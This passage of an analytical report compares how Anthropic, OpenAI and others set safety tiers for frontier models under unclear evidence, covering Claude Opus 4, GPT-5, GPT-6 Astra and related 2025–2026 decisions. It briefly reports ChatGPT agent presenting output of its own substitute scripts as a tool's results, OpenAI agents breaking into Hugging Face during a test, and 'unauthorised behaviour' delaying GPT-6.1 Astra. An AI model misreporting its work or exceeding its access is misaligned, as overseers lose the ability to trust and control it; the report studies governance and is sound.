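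Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks are closer to OpenAI's. In 2025, Microsoft's had staff assign a risk level from low to critical after a deeper assessment, and Amazon's made safeguards depend on a finding that a model had reached a threshold. Neither framework moves Model X to a higher tier merely because the evidence is unclear.

METR's template for companies behind the frontier, which no developer has to follow, is the closest match to Anthropic's old default. A company using it adopts the stronger safeguards when it "cannot establish reasonably strong evidence" that a capability is absent, and halts development and deployment until they are in place. An internal committee and an outside organisation decide together which capabilities the evidence rules out. Model X would therefore need the stronger safeguards, and the company could not clear it alone. METR warns that this part of the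 template may not be adequate for the most advanced developers.

### The three wording differences that matter most

Swapping phrases between the frameworks shows which ones decide Model X's tier.

1. *An instruction for unresolved evidence.* If OpenAI added Anthropic's "unable to make the required showing" to the advisory group's options, Model X would go to High as soon as the group admitted that it could not tell. Without those words, version 2.2 would leave Model X to the two officers' judgement. No other change affects the outcome as much.

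2. *"Strong evidence" or "holistic judgment".* Suppose Anthropic had kept its default but let the officers weigh everything together. They could point out that 88 of the 100 novices failed even with Model X's help, decide that they had made the showing, and keep it at Level 2.

3. *The treatment of an unfinished test.* Suppose Model X had failed all 20 biology tests and a large trial had found no benefit, but the materials test was still incomplete. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy it would still move up if the untested route carried substantial risk. OpenAI would have to wait for the result if the test was automated. Google DeepMind could release the model if it judged the other evidence sufficient.

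## Precautionary designations in 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with Level 3 safeguards. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, its first model at that level for biological risk, and in August it did the same with GPT-5. Neither company claimed that its models had crossed the threshold, and the evidence on whether they had was mixed.

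### What Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the weapons threshold but could not "clearly rule out" the risk. The company called the Level 3 safeguards a "precautionary, provisional action".

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25 per cent for the control group, 42 per cent for the Sonnet 4 group (1.70 times the control score) and 63 per cent for the Opus 4 group (2.53 times). All participants still made critical errors.

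Anthropic had estimated that a ratio up to 2.8 kept the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more created significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but the company decided it was too close to rule out the need for Level 3. That was sensible given how small the trial was. If the control group had averaged 22.5 per cent instead of 25, the ratio would have been 2.8, and Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either way for the 25 per cent average.

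However, the trial could not have shown that a model had the capability. Because the control group scored 25 per cent, even perfect plans in the other group would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a gain of 80 percentage points, was also impossible to meet, because the largest possible gain was 75. The trial could only rule the capability out or leave the question open, so under a rule that required positive evidence, its results would never have moved a model to Level 3.

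The other tests pointed in different directions:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, ratio to control group | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Virology task 1, five attempts | Rule out below 50%; rule in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2, five attempts | Rule out below 50%; rule in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
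| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

In the two virology tasks, the model worked as an agent through the design and laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen. Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on one task and fell between the rule-out and rule-in marks on the other. Both models did slightly worse than their predecessors on the knowledge questions, but Anthropic considered the manual grading unreliable. The image questions were no longer informative because the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the experts.

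Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models over three days. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk at some steps toward a weapon, but also made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers. The trial ratio, the knowledge questions and those mistakes would have made a weak case that there was "strong evidence" the skills were absent, though a company that wanted to keep Opus 4 at Level 2 could have cited them.

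Two features of the process made that case harder to write. Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model and included all their scores in the report to the decision-makers, not only those of the released version. A separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, also reviewed and criticised the testers' report before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided.

### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at Level 2

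Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 in the lower tier, although the model's virology scores of 55 and 63.5 per cent fell in the range where the company's rules required more evaluation. Anthropic described the model as below the rule-in threshold. This was the wrong comparison because the policy required evidence that the model lacked the dangerous capabilities, so the case for the lower tier had to rest on the other tests.

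Those tests did support a lower tier for Sonnet 4. Its trial ratio would have reached 2.8 only if the control group's average had been 10 points lower, compared with 2.5 points for Opus 4. Deloitte found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already cleared, and clearly weaker than Opus 4. But the trial used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released model. Anthropic planned further testing and did not expect it to change the decision.

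The decision was reasonable but less secure than the one on Opus 4, where an error would only have led to unneeded safeguards. It also shows that the default left room for judgement in 2025, since two models from the same family had unclear virology results and the officers could weigh the remaining evidence differently for each.

### Ruling out Level 4 at the same time

Moving Opus 4 to Level 3 obliged Anthropic to check it against the next weapons threshold, substantial help to a state programme. Anthropic described its work on such threats as preliminary and relied on three main pieces of evidence:

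- On questions about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways, Opus 4 averaged 45 per cent and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 41, a difference within the margins of error. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that wrote the questions, expected human experts to score about 10 per cent, but nobody had a pass mark.
- On six computational biology tasks, the models were clearly below the rule-out line on four. On one of the others, half the outputs from the two new models were above it. Some tasks were also contaminated, because a model could find the answers in published papers.
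- One bioengineering and biosecurity expert spent two days with the model and found some useful help in at least one place, but no overall advance on Sonnet 3.7.

For the automated-research threshold, all the Anthropic researchers surveyed agreed that Opus 4 could not do an entry-level researcher's work, and the model scored well below the company's cutoffs on most tests.

Much of the weapons evidence shows only that Opus 4 was no better than a model already considered safe. Anthropic warned that gradual improvement on the biology questions could hide the crossing of a threshold, so it did not treat them as strong evidence. The conclusion that Opus 4 did not need Level 4 safeguards was probably right, because the state-programme threshold is much higher than the novice one. But doubt would have had far more serious consequences at Level 4 than at Level 3, since Anthropic had no Level 4 safeguards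 and its policy did not allow it to release a model that might need them.

### How much Anthropic had built beforehand

The Level 3 safeguards were largely in place when Anthropic decided to use them. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, real-time filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring afterwards, and rapid fixes for newly found jailbreaks. All four were in operation for Opus 4.

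Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved on some weapons-related tests but did not need Level 3 protections. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic then decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not determined that they were necessary. The company wanted to be ready before the protections were required and to improve them through use. Before releasing Opus 4, it also ran a bug bounty that tested the new filters on Sonnet 3.7.

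Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needed the model's weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, as the October plans had set out. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights, which was not in those plans. Since the weights are very large, a thief would have to move them slowly or cause a noticeable surge in traffic. Anthropic called these limits preliminary. By then 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security and related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range it had expected.

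Anthropic's real-time filters initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The company explained in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it read the deployment standard in a "largely qualitative" way, as a duty to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly.

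Anthropic chose Level 3 before the final results on Opus 4, so the case is an imperfect test of the default clause. The launch announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, explains the decision by noting both that the policy requires the higher standard for a model not yet shown to be far enough below a threshold and that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". If Anthropic had already settled on Level 3, the clause did not change the outcome in May. It may have mattered earlier, because a developer that knows an unclear result will raise the tier has a reason to start building the required safeguards.

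### The security change eight days earlier

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May and removed sophisticated insiders from the groups that Level 3 security had to stop. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, dates the Level 3 announcement to 22 May. On the day of the launch, a post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum.

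The timing supports that suspicion. A company that promises a level of security, then lowers it a week before the first model that requires it, has met its commitment partly by weakening it. Anthropic's October 2024 plans had included simulated insider attacks and a programme against insider threats.

Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". It argued that the weapons danger comes more from jailbreaks available to many people than from a stolen copy of the model, an argument that would have been just as strong months earlier. The company also promised to keep strengthening its protection against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels.

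The amendment removed Anthropic's duty to show that its protection against people with access to the relevant systems was good enough, though in practice a lone employee still needed a second person's approval to reach the weights. The activation report assessed the new controls against the amended wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic could have met the old one. The criticism of the amendment's timing is therefore stronger than the criticism of Opus 4's security.

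### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI chose its High safeguards for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. According to the product's system card, *ChatGPT agent*, the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its definition of High. It chose the safeguards because earlier models were already "on the cusp" and this one was somewhat better. OpenAI reasoned that several increases that each looked minor could together carry a model past the threshold.

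This reasoning avoids a weakness in Anthropic's case against Level 4, where each model can seem safe because it is only a little better than the last. OpenAI acted because the model was close to the threshold and improving. The lack of definitive evidence does not explain the decision, since OpenAI also lacked such evidence for much weaker models. OpenAI had no written rule for how close to the threshold a model had to be.

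The automated tests showed little change. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the agent scored no higher than earlier models, though even the much older GPT-4o beat the human average of 40 per cent. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any other model tested but below the median expert's 42 per cent.

SecureBio, which tested the agent for OpenAI, found larger gains on work that required searching and combining sources. On ten very hard questions that depended on finding obscure publications, the agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Two virologists spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the agent and found that it could combine background knowledge, experimental design and protocols in a single exchange. However, when it failed to install a protein-design tool, it wrote substitute scripts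 and presented their output as the tool's.

Some of this evidence was poor. A change to the product partway through SecureBio's testing made the agent answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of a long series of steps, which lowered its scores. Scores could also have been too high, because an agent with web access might look up an answer it could not have worked out.

The most important missing evidence was a trial with novices. *Human uplift trials*, the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of seven developers, lists Anthropic's planning trial and no such trial for OpenAI or the other five. OpenAI had seven experts use a version of the agent without refusals for three to five hours each and rate how much it would help people at different skill levels. These ratings are useful, but they are predictions about novices rather than measurements.

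To test for the next tier up, Critical, experts from the security contractor Signature Science tried to get the model to help design new biological threats. They rated none of the sessions as Critical. The model could summarise published work, but they found that it gave no significant help beyond existing resources.

OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *GPT Agent is standing by*, lists the safeguards as threat modelling, training to refuse dangerous dual-use requests, always-on classifiers and monitors of the model's reasoning, and procedures for acting against misuse. The company also had experts review requests that its systems flagged, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). The magazine quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying that releasing the model without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible".

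*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the decision to act without definitive evidence a best practice for the industry. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the system card, objected that OpenAI had not stated whether its High security controls were in place, and that the standard was too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that they were. Both can be right, because NTI praised the classification while the review criticized what followed from it. A precautionary designation protects the weights only if the company also applies the tier's security controls.

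### GPT-5

GPT-5 followed in August, with test results that gave even weaker support for a High designation. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI repeated that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High and described it as still on the cusp. Its main stated reason for the designation was "organizational readiness" for future updates that might be more capable.

SecureBio found GPT-5's reasoning model roughly equal to o3 in biology. On SecureBio's virology test, GPT-5 scored 41.4 per cent and o3 scored 42.0, compared with 22.6 for human experts. GPT-5 did better than o3 on the hardest biology questions (47.6 per cent against 44.1) and worse on questions about human pathogens (53.7 against 58.3). On OpenAI's new test of mistakes in unpublished laboratory protocols, GPT-5 beat o3 by one percentage point.

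OpenAI had placed o3 below High earlier that year, so o3 and GPT-5 ended up in different tiers within a few months despite having similar ability in biology. This can happen when a company has no written default. A strict default might have put o3 at High as well. OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-5, but nobody could have predicted this from its framework, which does not mention readiness for later models as a reason to place a model at High.

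### Whether a model can leave the higher tier

Anthropic described Level 3 for Opus 4 as provisional and said it might remove the protections if further testing showed the model was below the threshold. Leaving Level 3 would have required the same strong evidence that Anthropic lacked in May. The planning trial had a 13-point margin of error. If that margin shrinks with the square root of the group size, cutting it to 3 points would take about 19 times as many participants, or nearly 200 in each group, and Anthropic would have had a newer model to test by the time it recruited them.

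The next model in the line was an update, Claude Opus 4.1. The contents list in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum* puts tests for ruling out Level 4 first and labels the Level 3 tests "additional", which suggests that the company no longer treated Level 3 as the open question. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promised to keep protections at least as strong as Level 3 against known chemical and biological weapons, without having to settle whether Opus 4 had needed them.

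The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used leading mid-2025 systems, is the closest thing to a later test of that generation of models. Its result was inconclusive, so it does not confirm or reverse any of the designations.

Later tests of GPT-5 would probably not have reversed its designation, because OpenAI made it mainly to prepare for other models. GPT-5's successors seem to have inherited the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model's overall protections as similar to those of earlier models in the series, with added protections for High capability in cybersecurity.

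Developers are most likely to lower the tier for smaller models, since they can argue that these are weaker than a model they have already tested. However, a smaller model can need its own tests even when the larger one has passed. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the smaller GPT-5 reasoning model did noticeably better than the full-sized one, and with hints it was the first OpenAI model to complete a difficult scenario involving an online shop. OpenAI attributed this to differences in how the two models construct solutions and kept the whole series below High in cybersecurity.

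Anthropic can exempt a customer from the real-time filters more easily than it can move a model out of Level 3. It exempts some users whose legitimate business needs require it, after staff manually check the organisation's legitimacy, information security and record of following the company's policies. These exemptions make it less burdensome to keep a model at Level 3, and so reduce the pressure to prove that the model never needed to be there.

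### What the higher tier cost users

Anthropic published refusal rates for Opus 4, but they probably don't include wrongful refusals caused by the Level 3 safeguards. On tens of thousands of harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, Opus 4 wrongly refused 0.07 per cent, compared with 0.23 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 0.45 per cent for Sonnet 3.7. The results for harmful prompts include a separate row for Opus 4 with the Level 3 safeguards on, but the results for harmless prompts do not.

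An average across many subjects would also hide much of the burden on biologists. Suppose that 2 per cent of the harmless prompts were about biology and the filters wrongly blocked 5 per cent of those. The overall refusal rate would rise by 0.1 percentage points, to 0.17 per cent, and Opus 4 would still appear to refuse less than Sonnet 4.

With the safeguards on in the same tests, Anthropic's systems blocked every harmful biology answer that Opus 4 had given, and the share of harmless responses to harmful prompts rose from 98.43 to 98.76 per cent.

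Anthropic expected false alarms to affect only a narrow range of traffic and reported a moderate increase in computing costs. To keep the cost down, it released smaller filters than an earlier version that outsiders had tested, and set a lower target for false alarms. It conceded that the released filters might therefore be less robust than the earlier results implied.

In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5 rarely or never refused questions in the standard sets, but the version with safeguards refused every prompt in the longer and agent-based biology tests. This suggests that it would also have refused a virologist who wanted help with a similar long task. However, the prompts tested hazardous skills, so the result doesn't measure how many legitimate requests were refused.

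## Cases where the higher tier's safeguards were not ready

When Anthropic and OpenAI made their precautionary designations in 2025, each already had most of the next tier's safeguards. A sceptic could infer that developers treat a model as past a threshold when doing so is easy, and find the evidence good enough for the lower tier when the safeguards are missing. The 2026 cases are a better test of this suspicion because in several of them the safeguards were unfinished, undefined or in dispute.

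The 2025 cases can't settle whether developers delay designations until their safeguards are ready, because an honest developer that anticipates a capability and builds safeguards early, as OpenAI's framework instructs, would leave much the same record. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest developer has safeguards ready for 80 per cent of its designations, and that a developer who waits has them ready every time. The honest developer would still have them ready for three designations in a row about 51 per cent of the time (0.8³). After three such designations, someone who started with even odds between the two explanations should put the probability that the developer waits at about 66 per cent.

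Placing a model in the higher tier before the safeguards existed would be much stronger evidence that readiness does not determine the tier, because a developer who waits for readiness would never do this. Keeping a model in the lower tier after an unclear result, even though the safeguards were ready, would also be much stronger evidence, since something other than readiness must have determined the tier.

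### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Anthropic's decisions on Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, concerned its automated-research threshold, which a model reaches when it can replace a junior researcher. Level 3 security was already in place, so the only new requirement under the default would have been a written case on the risk from models pursuing their own goals.

By then, models had passed the software tasks that Anthropic once used to rule out this threshold. Anthropic now had to judge the job as a whole, including work that takes weeks and has no clear pass mark. The main evidence left was the opinion of people who work with the model. Anthropic had already surveyed its researchers about Opus 4 in 2025.

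Staff opinion is useful here because a junior researcher's colleagues understand the job better than any benchmark can measure it. But surveying more people at Anthropic would not fix some of its weaknesses. Staff judge the model with the tools they have now, whereas the policy also covered what better elicitation might bring out before the next round of tests. They all work for a company with an interest in the answer, and they probably share assumptions about which parts of research are hard. It is also easy for them to answer "no" under the definition, because a model that does nine-tenths of the job has not fully automated it.

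Anthropic noted in the system cards for both models that it was getting harder to rule out the threshold with confidence. In its February statement, it said it preferred not to "rely solely" on its assessments, but it still determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. That determination may well have been correct. Nine months later, after Anthropic had trained several stronger models, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is only indirect support, since junior researchers seldom make the most important contributions either.

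However, the policy required strong evidence that the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic did not want to rely on its evidence alone, which comes close to admitting that the evidence was not strong. On a strict reading, Anthropic had not met the requirement, so the default to the higher tier should have applied.

Accepting the default would have taken Anthropic very little extra work, because the sabotage risk report it had already promised covers much of the same ground as the missing written case. Unready safeguards therefore don't explain why it treated the model as below the threshold. Under the break-even rule, a safeguard that takes almost no work is worth adding even if the model is very unlikely to be past the threshold.

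The lack of safeguards may still have mattered one tier further up. If Anthropic had treated Opus 4.6 as past the threshold, its policy would have required checking the model against the next threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. That threshold called for Level 4 safeguards, which Anthropic had not defined. Anthropic would also have given up the simplest argument that the model couldn't dramatically speed up research, which is that it couldn't do a junior researcher's job. Nothing in Anthropic's statement shows that this influenced its decision, but a company has a reason to avoid a tier if the safeguards for the next one are undefined.

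### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model the company had treated as High in cybersecurity at launch, and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the decision as a precaution.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then complained that OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without putting in place all the safeguards that tier requires. For models at that tier, OpenAI's framework calls for protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI answered that it had meant this requirement for models that can also work on their own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex was not one of them.

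Under the framework's wording, OpenAI can meet the requirement by showing that a model lacks autonomy, so if the evidence is unclear, the company needs another protection, such as monitoring. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement does not apply until a model has long-range autonomy, so unclear evidence does not oblige the company to do anything. For example, if a programming agent finished half of a set of day-long tasks without help, the framework's wording would require monitoring, but OpenAI's reading might not.

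OpenAI's position has some merit, because a model that can't follow a plan for long has little opportunity to do harm inside the company's systems, however much it knows about software flaws. But a precautionary designation loses much of its value if the developer doesn't also err on the side of caution when deciding which safeguards the model needs.

This case fits the sceptic's account fairly well. OpenAI accepted the tier, disputed the one safeguard it was accused of leaving out, and faced few consequences beyond a public complaint. In July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, the company was not monitoring the model involved. By 7 August, OpenAI had monitors checking for misalignment in every agentic use of its newest model, including during training and evaluation, so the safeguard was at least feasible within six months.

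### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a developer acting before the safeguards were ready. Over a few days in early August, tests showed a large advance in its programming and cyberattack skills. OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability, and announced this the next day. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

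OpenAI's own posts, among them *Path to Astra*, and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) give the order of events:

- 7 August: OpenAI pauses internal work on Astra that does not yet meet its new security requirements.
- 18 August: OpenAI announces a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and keeps its largest planned training run on hold.
- 28 August: the large run goes ahead.
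- 1 September: OpenAI designates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, its first model at that level.
- 3 September: OpenAI begins rolling Astra out to selected customers.

On 7 August the framework contained no Critical standard for safeguards, and OpenAI was still building many of the controls it wanted, including isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and better protection for the model's weights. It had not yet given outside testing partners its recommended controls.

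OpenAI commits in its framework to halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. The August pause was narrower, stopping only the work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI also listed its controls without saying which combination would be enough for a Critical model, so outsiders could not tell when a halt under the framework would have ended.

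This did not break the framework, because the halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and the August controls arguably met that requirement. Under a default-to-higher-tier clause, the halt would have begun on 7 August. The formal designation came 25 days later, four days after the large training run went ahead. By then OpenAI could cite new controls, so the promise to halt had little practical effect.

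OpenAI may have waited to use the word "Critical" until its safeguards were ready, but it may also have spent the three weeks confirming its August results, which it had described as preliminary while it was still running benchmarks. The dates fit either explanation. The August announcement is harder to reconcile with the first, because OpenAI told the public about the danger within a day of reaching its conclusion, when it had no finished safeguards.

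The decision led to the two-week pause, the delay to the large run, and OpenAI's restrictions on the release. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyberattack abilities.

A few weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI held back another model for a different reason. It halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The framework's capability thresholds do not measure such behaviour. OpenAI evidently accepted a delay that no published default required, but outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the framework.

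### Anthropic's declaration in November 2026

According to Techkoll, the Financial Times reported on the eve of Anthropic's stock-market debut on 19 November that the company had activated part of its policy. This was almost certainly the automated-research threshold of version 3.4, because Anthropic had declared it met eight days earlier in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

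Anthropic reached the declaration in stages, which Zinner traced through three versions of the filing. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

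The trigger was therefore a finding and not a failure to rule something out. The finding was unusual because Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and explicitly not on observations of current models. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of one model, on 9 November. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold and called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that this is compatible with the finding, which is about where the company's research is heading and not about a single model.

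The declaration appeared in a securities filing, an odd place to announce a safety decision. On 5 November McCandlish had promised a report "in the coming weeks" on Anthropic's standing under its policy, but the declaration reached investors before the report appeared. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. However, a company can face legal claims for misleading investors, so it has a stronger reason to be frank in a filing than in a voluntary report.

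#### How fast Anthropic was moving

The best outside evidence came from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff from mid-August to late October. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

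If a capability index rose 10 points a year before October 2025, the estimate implies that it has risen about 19 points a year since, with a plausible range of 15 to 28. A doubling would be 20 points a year. Anthropic's threshold uses a somewhat different baseline, but the measurements clearly could not show whether progress had doubled.

Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model gave a much higher figure for their own work, estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such self-reports tend to be too high, but a twelvefold gain in productivity is compatible with progress only doubling. Suppose that a research project spends 60 per cent of its time on work that people do and 40 per cent waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the human part 12 times as fast, that part takes 5 per cent of the original time, so the whole project takes 45 per cent and finishes about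 2.2 times as fast.

Much of the acceleration appeared in models that Anthropic had not released, three of which it had finished training between July and October. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from one jump. Including the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. If AI's contribution is growing, as METR found, even a modest forecast would predict more than a doubling from the next models. Anthropic's decision to rely on expectations was therefore reasonable, and also cautious, because it could have waited for a measurement above 2.

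#### Whether Anthropic could have declared it in August

Anthropic had come close to the same conclusion three months earlier. In its public August Risk Report, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

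METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The uncertainty is so wide that the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical meaning. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July, the date the Risk Report covered, was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward the view that they had not. But according to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought after the November assessment that the threshold for dramatic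 acceleration appeared to have been crossed already.

A company that finds it "plausible" that it has passed a threshold has not shown that it is below it. Under a clause like the one in version 2.2, which it later dropped, Anthropic would have had to act in August as though it had passed the threshold. Under version 3.4, the threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is, so the company could have the same doubts for three months without any consequence.

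Version 3.4 also made the definition stricter by adding the comparison with the fastest earlier pace. It took effect on 8 July, one week before the date the August report covered. No published evidence shows that the July models would have met the older definition but not the new one, although the timing looks bad.

#### What was ready, and what it cost

Some of what the threshold requires was ready by November. Anthropic's plan includes internal jailbreak testing that outperforms its bug bounties, which was already a goal on its Roadmap. The company met that goal on 6 October, 35 days before the determination and almost three months ahead of its target. A sceptic could take the timing as a sign that Anthropic was preparing to meet the requirements before it made the declaration.

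Other parts were less advanced. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, which suggests it had not waited until everything was in place. On 30 November it postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet before training, and was using the time to protect its weights and improve alignment.

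Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved, and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said this number was typical of what AI-assisted searches were finding across the industry.

Amodei called the delay substantial, because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and described it as a proactive step toward a higher standard. Mathur's account does not connect the delay with the threshold, so the delay should not be counted as a consequence of the policy. But the account does show that Anthropic declared the threshold met while its safeguards for the next model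 were, by its own standard, unfinished.

### Comparing the explanations

| Case | State of the safeguards | Decision | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Almost all in place; one written case missing | Below the threshold | A sabotage risk report it had already promised |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Protection against misalignment in dispute | High, as a precaution | A public complaint |
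| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | No written Critical standard; controls under construction | "Cannot rule out", then Critical 25 days later | A training pause, a delayed run and a restricted release |
| Anthropic's automated-research threshold, November 2026 | One planned measure complete, others unfinished | Met, on expected progress | Mostly work already planned; a training delay followed, with no stated link |

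Whether the safeguards were ready does not by itself explain how developers acted. Anthropic had nearly all the safeguards it needed for Opus 4.6 and still declined to apply the default, while OpenAI issued its warning about Astra before it had the safeguards. Developers seem willing to admit doubt before they are ready, but less willing to accept the most burdensome consequence their own frameworks attach to it. OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra, and it interpreted the requirements for GPT-5.3-Codex as excluding a burdensome safeguard. No company in the four cases stopped all work on a model because a tier's safeguards did not exist.

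The evidence also explains a good deal. Astra's test results changed within days, and OpenAI changed its statement accordingly. Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, even though it had not met its own standard of proof. Its November declaration followed a real acceleration that outsiders had examined. An honest reading of the evidence is a weaker explanation for the August report, because the public wording was more definite than the private estimate behind it.

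Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason to declare the threshold met. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Techkoll, accuses the company of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling prospective investors that self-improving AI is its competitive advantage. In the filing, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* A company that tells investors its progress has doubled is reporting a risk and also advertising its lead. The declaration could still be true, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic is willing to accept a disadvantage.

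Changes to the policy itself best fit the Anthropic cases. Two weeks after writing that the entry-level research threshold was becoming hard to rule out, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that did not include the threshold. Critics quoted by Mint, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, object in particular that the rewrite also removed the company's commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate.

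The rewrite also changed what Anthropic had to do after declaring a threshold met. Version 2.2 already had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which called for Level 4 safeguards that Anthropic had never defined. If the company had declared that threshold met in January 2026, a strict reading would have barred it from deploying or even storing the model. When it declared a similar threshold met in November, the rewritten policy required logging, security research and reports, so Anthropic could acknowledge the capability without first building the missing safeguards.

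## Who may declare a model ruled out, and how outsiders can check

In every case described so far, a few people inside the company that built the model made the decision. Outsiders can influence such a decision if the company invites them in. Otherwise they can only examine it afterwards, using what the company publishes.

### The people who decide

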